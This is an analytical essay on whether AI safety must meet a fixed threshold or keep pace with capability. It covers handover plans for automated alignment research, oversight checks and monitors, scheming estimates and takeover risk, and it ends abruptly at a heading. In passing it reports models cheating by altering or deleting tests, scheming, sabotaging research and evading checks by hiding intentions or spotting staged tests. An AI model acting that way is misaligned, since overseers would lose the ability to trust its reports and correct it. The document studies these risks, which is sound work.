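# Must AI Safety Clear a Fixed Threshold or Keep Pace with Capability?

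## Two meanings of "safety is falling behind"

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Many people who work on it say that it is falling behind AI capability, meaning what the systems can do. This statement has two meanings, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts. Suppose safety researchers double what they know over some years, while the capability of the best systems grows tenfold. If researchers already knew enough at the start to keep any later system safe, however powerful, the lag does no harm. If more powerful systems need better safety methods, the lag may be fatal, because developers may now be running systems that their methods cannot make safe.

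Public warnings are often ambiguous between the two meanings. In early 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, described a gap between the pace of technological advancement and "our ability to implement effective safeguards", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This compares a speed with a level, so it is unclear what the gap consists of. It could mean that safeguards will not be ready in time, or that they must keep improving for as long as the systems do.

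### Capability, safety and the margin

A little notation makes the difference exact. The capability level, C, is how powerful an AI system is, expressed as a single number. The safety level, S, is the stock of knowledge and methods available for making AI systems safe, again as a single number. The requirement curve, R(C), gives the safety level that it takes to keep a system of capability C within an accepted risk. The margin is the safety level minus the requirement at the current capability level:

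margin = S − R(C)

When the margin is below zero, the system is not safe enough.

People who believe in a fixed threshold think the curve goes flat. Once researchers reach a certain safety level, S₀, further gains in capability require no further gains in safety. On this view, S must reach S₀ before C reaches C₀, the level at which systems become dangerous. The growth rates of S and C matter only because they determine which level is reached first.

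People who believe in a rising requirement think the curve R(C) keeps climbing. In their view, S must be at least R(C) at every dangerous capability level that developers reach, and researchers can never stop working on safety. Developers are then in a rate race, in which safety must grow at least as fast as the requirement once they have used up any existing margin.

An invented example shows how much depends on the curve. S goes from 10 to 20 while C goes from 10 to 100, as in the opening case, and the requirement starts at 8, so the margin starts at 2.

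| Requirement curve | R(C) at C = 10 | R(C) at C = 100 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Doubles when capability grows tenfold | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Grows in proportion to capability | 8 | 80 | −60 |

Safety has to keep pace with the requirement, which may rise much more slowly than capability. Suppose the requirement doubles while capability grows tenfold. If safety more than doubles, the developers end with a larger margin than they had at the start. Comparing only the growth of safety with the growth of capability therefore can't show whether safety is falling behind the requirement.

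Safety can also grow faster than capability and still fall short of a fixed threshold. Suppose S must be at least 8 once C reaches 100. If S rises from 1 to 4 while C rises from 50 to 100, safety has quadrupled and capability has only doubled, but S is still half the required level.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines a gap between AI capability and the capability to control AI, and shows by subtraction that the gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than control. The paper says that this result follows from the definitions, and that only operational measurements could establish that AI is in fact outpacing control. Even then, it adds, "direction of change does not settle adequacy". Judging safety by the gap alone assumes that each extra unit of capability needs one extra unit of control, which is part of what the two camps disagree about.

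Falling behind may also make it harder to catch up. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a mathematical model from an AI research group, builds on the fact that developers increasingly use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. These assistants are useful as long as people can notice and correct any tendency to be uncooperative. If human oversight falls behind, people lose the tools they were using to keep up, and the loss of control becomes stable. In the model, control depends on continuous trends that somebody has to manage throughout, rather than passing to machines in a single event. This is an almost pure rate race. The results depend on uncertain estimates, such as how often well-meant development work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, so the model is more useful for showing how such a race could go wrong than how likely that is.

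### Once-and-done and ongoing problems

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) starts with a puzzling difference in how people talk about AI safety. Some talk of finding a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, as if investment in safety could then stop. Others talk of paying a safety tax (spending on safety as a ratio of spending on capability), as if the payments would never end. Cotton-Barratt proposed plotting the safety level a dangerous technology needs against its capability level, and treating the two ways of talking as different shapes of that curve. Technologies other than AI offer examples of both shapes.

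The curve for a once-and-done problem levels off. Engineers solved the problem of noisy signals with error-correcting codes, which add spare information to a message so that the receiver can restore what noise damages. Builders can deal with fire by using fire-resistant materials, which still work in buildings much larger than people first had in mind. Once somebody finds such a solution, applying it takes only a small share of the effort that goes into the technology as a whole.

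For ongoing problems, the curve keeps climbing. Cotton-Barratt's example is computer security, where each advance in the underlying infrastructure opens new ways to attack it, so defenders have to keep adapting.

He thought the division was too simple and that a mixture of the two is common, where people solve a major problem but must keep making a smaller investment indefinitely. Even his own examples are mixed. Error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency a little, and individual security holes can often be fixed cleanly and permanently, although new ones keep appearing. For AI, this raises the awkward question of whether researchers can solve the potentially catastrophic part once or whether it will keep returning. A company could tolerate an endless supply of small faults if it had settled the dangerous ones, but it could not tolerate dangerous faults that kept appearing, even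 if it had settled the small ones.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no one brilliant idea will solve AI safety, and that developers will need many imperfect layers of defence, along with a good deal of work on safety infrastructure before and after they release a system. This argument counts against an easy solution, but less against a fixed threshold. A developer might spend years building the layers and then find that they work for every later system too, in which case the requirement would be high but would not rise.

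### The capability frontier and the safety range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) offered a toy model of the same problem. He placed AI systems on a single scale of capability and marked two points for each developer. The capability frontier is the most capable system the developer has built or deployed. The safety range is the most capable system the developer could build or deploy safely. The main task is to keep the frontier within the range.

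Three things help keep the frontier within the safe range. Safety progress extends the range and makes it easier to build a system of a given capability safely. Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range lie and forecasts where the next step will put them. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when the next step would take it out of range. Carlsmith compared the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and they need the self-control to wait until they have cleared the way (capability restraint).

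The requirement curve and the safety range describe the same relation. The range ends at the highest capability whose requirement the current safety level still meets. With the proportional curve from the table, S = 10 covers systems up to C = 12.5, and doubling S extends the range to C = 25, far short of a frontier at 100. With the curve that doubles for each tenfold gain, extended as a logarithm, the same doubling of S extends the range from about 18 to about 316. With a fixed threshold, the range stops just short of the dangerous level until researchers reach the threshold, however much they have learned, and then has no limit.

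The toy model fits either possibility. In a footnote, Carlsmith explained that the position of the safety range in his diagrams is only an illustration, and that a reader who thinks AI development is safe by default might draw no limit at all. His later writing leans towards a rising requirement. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written in his own name while he worked at the AI company Anthropic, he argued that people need enough time "at each stage" of development to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. A test repeated at every stage fits a requirement that keeps rising, though someone who believes in a fixed threshold could accept the test for the stages before that threshold.

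A commenter on the next essay in his series, "AI for AI safety", objected to the idea of a safety range. The commenter accepted the single scale of capability as a reasonable simplification and agreed that the capability frontier follows directly from it, but was less sure of the safety range, because an AI system's safety depends on a lot besides its capability. The range could mean the most capable system that a company could deploy safely if its staff did everything right by the best current understanding, which the commenter thought no company of more than about ten people had ever done in a new field. Or it could mean the most capable system that the company could deploy safely given how well its staff actually coordinate, which may be a much weaker system. The commenter also asked whose range matters, since humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its own.

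In his reply, Carlsmith pointed to the essay that introduced the model, where he had already listed many of these complications, including the number of developers and the possibility that a developer who can build a system safely may still choose an unsafe method. He wrote that he had tried richer schemes and decided that the added detail was not worth the loss of simplicity. He also said he found it natural to think that risk grows with frontier capability and that people's ability to make AI safe has to keep up.

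The reply is a fair defence of a tool for sorting strategies, but the objection still stands for anyone using the model to judge whether a particular company is safe. The notion of a safety level has the same weakness, because a company's knowledge protects nobody unless the company applies it. A margin above zero therefore means that safe development is possible, but a careless or hurried developer can still fail. The phrase "keep up" also implies that the requirement rises, and nothing in the model supports that assumption.

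### A standard of risk and an amount of work

Much of the confusion between the two meanings comes from measuring safety sometimes by risk and sometimes by the knowledge needed to limit that risk. The less risk a society accepts, the higher its requirement curve. Cotton-Barratt drew a separate line for each level of tolerated risk, and suggested that the lines may lie far apart for a problem as poorly understood as AI safety. But even if the accepted level of risk never changes, meeting it may take more and more knowledge.

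Suppose a government accepts a 1 per cent chance per year that an AI system does something disastrous. If the system takes 1,000 actions a year that could go disastrously wrong, each can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. If a more capable successor takes a million such actions a year, the limit for each falls to about 1 in 100 million. The engineers then need methods a thousand times as reliable to meet the same standard.

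Actual proposals have this form. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers set measurable targets for their safeguards, so that risk stays below a fixed tolerance "even as capabilities increase". Developers would estimate a probability for each step of a harmful scenario, calculate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and compare it with the tolerance. It is accurate to call this policy a fixed standard, and also to say that meeting it takes more work with every model. Here, "fixed threshold" means something stronger, that the safety level needed to hold risk constant stops rising.

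The word "threshold" has another use in AI policy that can lead to the same mistake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability thresholds, which are predefined capabilities at which a developer must add safety measures. Companies rely on them because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. A developer may proceed if its model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate measures are in place. Such a rule sets the capability level at which the requirement begins, but doesn't specify how the requirement changes above that level. A policy with several capability thresholds, each requiring heavier safeguards than the last, would make the requirement rise in steps.

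The amount of safety work can also grow while the knowledge it requires stays the same. A builder who fireproofs a thousand houses needs no more knowledge than one who fireproofs ten, but buys a hundred times as much material. When Cotton-Barratt suggested measuring capability and safety by the dollars or researcher-months needed to reach them, he noted that these totals combine the resources used for research with those used to apply it. If S stands for knowledge, a rising safety budget is therefore weak evidence that the requirement is rising.

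The choice of scale also affects comparisons of growth. A year of progress might be tenfold growth in capability measured by training compute, but 10 per cent growth on an index of test scores. The claim that capability is growing five times as fast as safety can therefore be true on one scale and false on another. The sign of the margin is less sensitive to scale. Stretching the capability scale does not change whether the current safety level covers the current system, and neither does stretching the safety scale, as long as S and R(C) are stretched together.

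The margin is sturdy in theory, but nobody can yet calculate it for a real system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger of losing control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. It notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in those units. Researchers can count papers, salaries and test results, but they do not know how much risk any of these removes.

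The question is pressing in 2026 because of compounding feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, expects this feedback to bring much faster gains in capability within a year or two (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Olson (2026) reported a similar warning from a group of AI pioneers in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Such gains would bring the deadline for meeting a fixed threshold closer, and would make a requirement that tracks capability rise faster. Much then depends on whether AI speeds up safety research too. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) pointed out that the necessary safety tax goes up if developers automate capability research sooner and comes down if they automate safety research sooner.

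## The view that a fixed threshold is enough

The prospect of AI doing safety research is also the main reason to think that people have to reach only one standard. One standard could be enough if researchers find a method that works at any level of capability, because the requirement curve would then go flat. It could also be enough if the curve keeps climbing but AI systems become good enough at safety research, and trustworthy enough to be left to it, to keep the margin above zero without further discoveries by people. The best-developed plans rely on this second possibility. They set a threshold for the ability and alignment of the first AI systems that do safety research. Once those systems meet it, people let AI take over the work of making later systems safe, a step called the handover.

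### The handover argument

The argument has four steps.

1. People build AI systems that can do safety research about as well as the best human researchers, and align them well enough to rely on their work.
2. People test these systems for misalignment and retrain any that fail.
3. The systems that pass work out how to align a slightly more capable successor.
4. The successor does the same for the next generation, and so on up to superintelligence, AI far more able than any human.

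Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described the starting point for this view in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike used the term for an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up the research needed to align stronger ones.

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and gave the team four years to work out how to align superintelligence. It also promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. This happened three years before the deadline, so it provides evidence about how long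 a company will keep such a promise, but little about whether the method works.

Carlsmith, who adopted Leike's term, argued for aiming at the lower target because building a trustworthy AI researcher at the level of top human experts is no harder than building a trustworthy superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher and then finish the job with its help. They may be able to build the researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided. He pointed out that people generally imagine developers reaching superintelligence by gradually automating capability research rather than by hand, and safety research could be automated the same way. This argument shows that the indirect route is open whenever the direct one is, but not that a company with such AI researchers will give them enough time and computing power for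 safety work. Carlsmith counted not doing so among the most serious ways the plan could fail.

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, divided the path to broadly superhuman AI into three periods. In the first, AI can't yet replace people in every job they can do remotely. In the second it can, and developers have it do their "homework" on safety. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman accepted some risk of misalignment in early human-level systems, because people will not yet trust them with the most important decisions and will probably catch bad behaviour before it causes a global catastrophe. But he held that before systems become substantially superhuman, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core of alignment, or a nearly as difficult substitute such as corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct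 it).

Bowman's checklist for the third period is empty. He wrote that developers who have not succeeded by then are unlikely to recover from a major error, and that automated systems will do any remaining research better than people could. People therefore have a fixed threshold to meet before that period begins. But he also assumed that alignment gets harder as systems get more powerful, so in his account the requirement keeps rising after people have finished their part of the work. *Success without dignity* treats aligned AI of about human level as a turning point, but it too lists maintaining alignment beyond that level as a separate challenge.

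### Checking the first generation

The second step needs tests that work. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a method for systems of about human-expert ability. Developers train a model and audit it by examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring it after release. If they find a warning sign, such as the model tampering with its own rewards, they look for the probable cause, rewind the training and try again. They repeat this until the signs disappear, or until they keep failing in the same way and have to change plans.

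Anthropic expects no single check to be reliable, but it thinks half a dozen good ones would catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment at this level of ability. To get past them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal representations, and tell real opportunities from staged ones, without being much cleverer than the people checking its work.

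One weakness of a fixed threshold is that every retry favours models that happen to pass the tests. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent checks could plausibly retry thousands of times without weakening the checks much, but a handful of retries could be too many for developers with only two or three checks.

How much to trust a model that has passed its safety checks also depends on how often training produces dangerously misaligned models. Suppose the checks catch 95 per cent of these models and never reject a sound one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 5 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If nine in ten do, the figure is about 31 per cent. Two people who agree on how good the checks are can therefore disagree on whether to trust a model that passes, because they differ on how often training goes wrong.

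Anthropic expects the method to stop working at some point above human-expert level. Existing training may fail to align systems that reason far better than people, and such systems may evade the checks in ways no human tester thought of. Anthropic's plan is to hand the search for new methods to the AI researchers it has aligned by then. The bumpers are meant to get it to that handover, and the case for a fixed threshold depends on what happens afterward.

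### Passing alignment on

The chain holds only if each generation passes on at least as much alignment as it received. Otherwise, small losses accumulate. If each generation keeps a share r of the previous generation's alignment, the share left after n generations is rⁿ.

| Kept per generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
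| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The percentages can also represent probabilities. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of being aligned when its predecessor was, the chance that all 50 generations are aligned is 61 per cent. The bottom row fits the example in which 5 per cent of the models that pass the checks are misaligned. For 90 per cent to remain after 50 generations, each generation must keep about 99.8 per cent of what the previous one had.

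Paul Christiano answered in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017) that an AI of the right kind would repair the losses. He argued that an AI which wants to help people stay in control will tell them about its flaws, because it expects them to want to know, and will help fix them. If it works on a successor, it will try to make that corrigible too. He compared this to a broad basin, where an AI that starts anywhere inside tends to move towards the bottom, becoming more corrigible over time. Developers then need to make an AI that starts inside the basin, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

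The result changes if AIs can repair inherited flaws. If each new generation introduces a fresh flaw of 1 percentage point but repairs half of the shortfall it inherits, the shortfall goes from 1 point to 1.5 and then 1.75, and never exceeds 2. If inherited flaws instead get 10 per cent worse each time, because a slightly misaligned AI does slightly worse safety work, the same fresh flaw of 1 point pushes the shortfall past 100 points in the 26th generation, and nothing is left. On Christiano's view, the fixed threshold is the edge of the basin, where repair begins to outpace damage. His argument gives a reason to think that the basin exists, but not a way to measure its width.

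*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, by a forum writer who posts as joshc, describes how developers might move in steps to more capable AI systems that they can trust. Developers first train agents to follow instructions on machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and check that they do. They then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks, and ask that system to build one that people can trust in other fields, such as diplomacy. Each request has to be within the abilities of the agents that receive it.

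joshc suggested that 12-month agents could supervise a stronger 24-month agent if many of them graded its work together. They could also train it on questions whose answers they withhold, such as old forecasting questions whose outcomes they can look up.

joshc also argued that no system in the chain has to align one vastly smarter than itself, so the task need not become much harder from one generation to the next. But dividing the climb into smaller steps doesn't help by itself. Suppose 50 steps lose 1 per cent each. Splitting every step in two and halving the loss gives 100 steps that lose 0.5 per cent each, and 61 per cent is left, as before. Smaller steps help only if the loss shrinks faster than the step. If halving the step cuts the loss to a quarter, 78 per cent is left. joshc's reason for optimism is that the labour available for oversight grows along with the capability that needs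 overseeing.

A repair mechanism can also break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. NASA's engineers could correct faults in the Viking 1 lander on Mars by sending it new software. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further corrections, and they lost it for good. Similarly, if an AI's willingness to accept correction is damaged, its developers may be unable to repair it.

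Carlsmith gives a partial reply in his account of the handover. He wrote that an expert-level AI researcher doesn't have to work unsupervised, and that people could let automated research run ahead while they evaluate the results and step in when they find a problem. People outside the system could then repair it, but only for as long as they can still judge the work.

### Able enough and still trustworthy

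Other critics doubt that anyone can complete the first step. In a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that joshc quoted, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment either. They argued that it would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment. Rogero (2025) makes the same objection in *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*.

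joshc replied that no single system has to outdo the geniuses. Developers need agents that they can trust with one-year research tasks, and they can run thousands of them together. If somebody ran a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher, joshc asked, would the copies suddenly want to take over? Carlsmith conceded part of the objection. He expected any AI that could seize control to be capable of top-level alignment research as well, but he drew a hopeful conclusion from this. Somebody will probably have AI with the necessary ability for at least some time before control is lost, and the difficulty lies in getting the work out of it safely.

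A commenter under joshc's post doubted that people could tell whether they were getting it. The commenter said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheated on programming tasks of about an hour, where people can automatically check whether it has altered the tests. People have no comparable check on whether a proposed change to an AI will make it follow instructions better or help it escape oversight. The commenter recalled an early experiment in which people graded a simulated robot hand on holding a ball. The hand learned to only appear to hold it, and the graders could not see the difference. An AI might similarly learn to produce safety arguments that only appear sound.

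joshc answered that people will not have to grade the work of later generations, because slightly weaker AI systems will do it. People have to align only the system at the start of the chain, and that system need not do more work than they can evaluate. This moves the whole burden onto the first system without making it disappear. If the safety research needed at the start is itself hard to judge, the commenter's objection still stands.

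Carlsmith was optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, since science has a good record of evaluating such work. He was less optimistic about conceptual research, where people have little to rely on except their own reasoning and human experts already disagree about which work is good. He proposed automating the experimental part first and using it to build better ways of evaluating the rest.

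This works only if the AI systems aren't scheming, that is, secretly working towards power of their own. A scheming system could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith worried that even with honest systems, such a young field might have too few training examples, and companies might not put in the effort and time. He said he had no fancy answer to these practical problems.

### The first critical try

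Yudkowsky also believes in a threshold, and his leads him to expect disaster. He sets it at the level of capability where AI could kill everyone if it turned against people. Whatever method people rely on must work when AI first reaches that level, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the institute's views, adds that many of the problems of aligning superintelligence don't naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so researchers would have to solve them on the first critical try.

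On this view, nobody can find out the required safety level, S₀, beforehand. An experiment that is safe to run is safe because the AI can't win, and a capable AI may know that. As Yudkowsky put it in 2026, lending someone ten dollars won't show whether they would steal a billion, because they can think about when stealing is worth it.

Yudkowsky accepted that people learn from earlier systems, but thought they would not learn enough. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, yet it lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. He thought that going from testable AI to superintelligence was a far larger change than going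 from a test chamber to space, and that researchers understand AI far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's claim that alignment must work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that earlier experiments and failures can teach people nothing about alignment. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects criticism of the argument, quotes his complaint that Yudkowsky conflates the two. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky denied holding the second claim, so their remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones.

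The same post quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had left out the most important period, between human-level AI and superintelligence. He thought this period might last months or years, and that people would first align a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on.

Yudkowsky argued this point with Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in the comments under *The Problem*. Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from infancy. One day the dragon will be able to burn the city, and its keepers will have to rely on what they learned while it was a harmless baby. He argued that it doesn't matter whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, or whether there are a hundred dragons instead of one.

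Shlegeris accepted that people can't avoid all risk when they move from safe to dangerous conditions. But Yudkowsky claimed that the move would probably fail, and the analogy did not establish that. Whether it fails depends on what changes between the two settings. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Shlegeris therefore distinguished the capability level at which AI systems start to want to take over from the level at which they could. If they start to want it long after they become able to do it, people will meanwhile have very capable helpers that are not plotting against them. If they start to want it long before, people can study the problem and test remedies while the systems are still weak. The worst case is that both arrive together, which he saw no strong reason to expect.

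Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between the safe and the dangerous conditions. People notice 12 of these changes in earlier systems and deliberately recreate another 6 to study them. Two-thirds of the solutions they have tested still work under the remaining 6 changes, but one-third fail, and everyone dies. He added that no existing society would take even this much care.

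Another commenter objected that two-thirds should be plenty if developers have built their safeguards so that any one of them is enough. For example, a single monitor that reliably detects bad intentions would let people switch the system off. Suppose there are six safeguards, each with an independent two-thirds chance of surviving. The chance of success is about 9 per cent if all six must work, and about 99.9 per cent if one is enough. Real safeguards fall somewhere between these cases, and they are unlikely to fail independently, because an AI clever enough to get round one may know how to get round several.

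Shlegeris doubted that so many things would change at once, since machine learning usually has few sudden jumps. Yudkowsky pointed out that current methods were already failing, as models deleted tests their code could not pass. Shlegeris replied that people had predicted this cheating years in advance. Based on anecdotes and a chart Anthropic had published, he believed it had become rarer as models became more capable. He thought that if careful researchers found remedies that kept working until AI could replace AI researchers, those remedies would probably work for one more tenfold increase in effective computing power.

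That defence covers only one of the many steps in the handover. It also assumes that researchers are careful, but Shlegeris expected real companies to be far more reckless. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent.

### Would aligned expert-level AIs be enough?

In the same comments, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, tried to locate the disagreement with a thought experiment. Suppose a company has AI systems that surpass the top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy, but are not much more capable than that. The systems are almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants, and try hard to do the right thing even on open-ended conceptual work that is hard to check. The company spends 20 per cent of its resources on making future models safe and 80 per cent on capability. Greenblatt thought this would probably turn out fine.

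Greenblatt's reason was the amount of work such systems could do. He guessed, with very wide error bars, that the company would have about 3 million years of AI labour per calendar year, with each copy running at 50 times human speed. A fifth of that is 600,000 years, or about 12,000 copies. In two months they would do what about 10,000 top experts do in 8 years, and in six months what those experts do in 25. The figures exclude any improvement in the systems over that time. Most of this work would have little computing power for experiments, though theoretical work needs less. He concluded that anyone who still expected disaster must believe either that capability would rise extremely fast or that alignment is very difficult, perhaps because it needs more computing power than the company has.

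A member of MIRI's staff who had worked on *The Problem* replied, but described themselves as an outlier there and was not defending the institute's central position. They thought Greenblatt had assumed what he needed to prove. They wrote that it is a mistake to assume that methods which may work on current models will also work on AI that can do research by itself, and that it is very hard to tell plans for aligning such AI from plans for aligning superintelligence. In their view, an AI capable of open-ended conceptual research that people can't easily check might already be dangerous in the ways that make superintelligence frightening. Greenblatt took this to mean that the real disagreement came earlier, over whether anyone could align the expert-level systems. If so, he said, people could reduce most of the problem to aligning systems of roughly human level and handing over to them.

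He did not think this part was easy. He estimated about a 40 per cent chance that such systems would scheme if no research was aimed at preventing it. If they didn't scheme, he saw no strong reason why ordinary experiments and improvements should fail to make them trustworthy enough, since people could make several attempts and study the results. But he would be sceptical of anyone who put the risk of this approach below 3 per cent, at least without the option of a long pause. He estimated roughly a 35 per cent chance that scheming would appear only after AI had surpassed the top experts and that people would have time to hand over the work successfully.

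The requirement also keeps rising in Greenblatt's thought experiment. He assumed that the AI systems would scheme at some later level of capability if too little safety work had been done by then. The company therefore keeps devoting a fifth of its resources to safety after the handover, and the AI researchers have to keep their safety work ahead of the capability that the other four-fifths produces.

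## The view that requirements rise with capability

In Greenblatt's thought experiment, the company never stops working on safety, and most handover plans are similar. The safety requirement keeps rising, and people expect AI to meet it. Others doubt that meeting any one standard, however high, can settle whether later systems will be safe. They have four reasons, each of which could be right even if the others are wrong.

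### Stronger systems are harder to check

A developer can show that a weak model is safe by showing that it can't do serious harm. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, the argument that a model will not commit sabotage may at first rest largely on the model's limitations. Once a model can commit sabotage, developers need evidence that it is not inclined to, along with monitoring and restrictions in case that evidence is wrong. Evidence about a model's inclinations is harder to collect than evidence about its limitations, because a model that would deceive its developers may also recognise their tests.

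In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a system becomes harder to supervise as the gap between its abilities and its overseer's grows, especially when it works at machine scale and speed. They therefore plan to have both people and AI oversee very powerful systems.

Suppose a model attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks and its monitors catch 99 per cent of the attempts, so one task in a million ends in harm. If a stronger model attempts harm just as rarely but gets past the monitors ten times as often, one task in 100,000 ends in harm. To return to the old level of risk, the developer has to improve the monitors or make the model ten times less likely to attempt harm.

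Even measuring what a model can do is getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it added that such automation was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Later systems may also do much of the research behind their own risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers at that stage consider the possibility that AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

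Checking is hard because of the gap in capability between the system and whoever checks it, so it need not get harder if the checkers improve equally fast. joshc's chain of agents, each supervising a slightly stronger one, depends on this. The argument is therefore a strong objection to oversight by people alone, whose abilities stay roughly the same, and a weaker objection to oversight by AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

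### Their failures do more damage

A more capable system can do more damage when it fails, so it has to fail less often if people want to keep the expected harm constant:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × damage per failure

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 tasks. If a failure of its successor does 100 times the damage, the failure rate has to fall to 1 in 100,000 to keep the total expected damage the same. If people also give the successor ten times as many tasks, the rate has to fall to 1 in a million.

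The developer also has to show that the system meets the new rate. If a system passes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

| System | Damage per failure | Permitted failure rate | Tests without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
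| Current system | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Successor | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Successor with ten times the tasks | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

The tests must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when a real failure would be a disaster.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes, which affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential disasters, which permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Expected harm may understate the difference, because an existential disaster leaves no chance to try again.

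However, growing potential damage can raise the requirement only up to a point. Once a system could kill everyone, a more capable one can't do much worse, so the permitted failure rate falls further only if such systems become more numerous or get more opportunities to fail. The damage also depends on how people use a system and how well they have prepared. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, so that attackers who obtain a dangerous model can do less with it.

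### New kinds of failure appear

Grey and Segerie argue that the abilities behind AI progress also create new categories of risk. A system that writes better code might write code to copy itself, and one that understands what people prefer might learn to manipulate them. A developer who tests only for self-copying won't detect manipulation, however good the test is.

The history of Anthropic's policy gives this argument some support. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development. In March 2025 it added another for models that could help state weapons programmes. That month it also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed cyber attacks as a danger for which the company could not yet set a threshold.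 The policy left out persuasion because the company did not understand it well enough.

But Anthropic has also relaxed a requirement. It first treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 it decided that the level of this ability it had originally considered did not require them.

New failures raise the requirement only if existing safeguards miss them. A filter that detects questions about pathogens won't stop a model from sabotaging the training of its successor. But if developers could make a model reliably honest with them, it might warn them about many kinds of problems, including some they had never considered. Developers therefore need less new knowledge when their existing safeguards are more general.

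### Methods that worked stop working

Developers can also fall short when the requirement stays the same, because some of their safety knowledge may stop working as systems become more capable. Transfer loss is the share that stops working. Suppose the safety level is 10 and the requirement stays at 8. If 30 per cent of the knowledge fails on the next generation of systems, the safety level drops to 7 and the margin goes from 2 to −1. Researchers then have to add 3 units to restore the old margin. If the same loss happens with every generation, they have to add 3 units each time, so they have to keep pace with capability even though the requirement is fixed.

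Training on human feedback could suffer such a loss. Once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, it may reward answers that only look good, as it did with the simulated robot hand. It may still work well on easier questions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the company would need new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful, and tests to show when its current techniques were failing.

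### The sharp left turn

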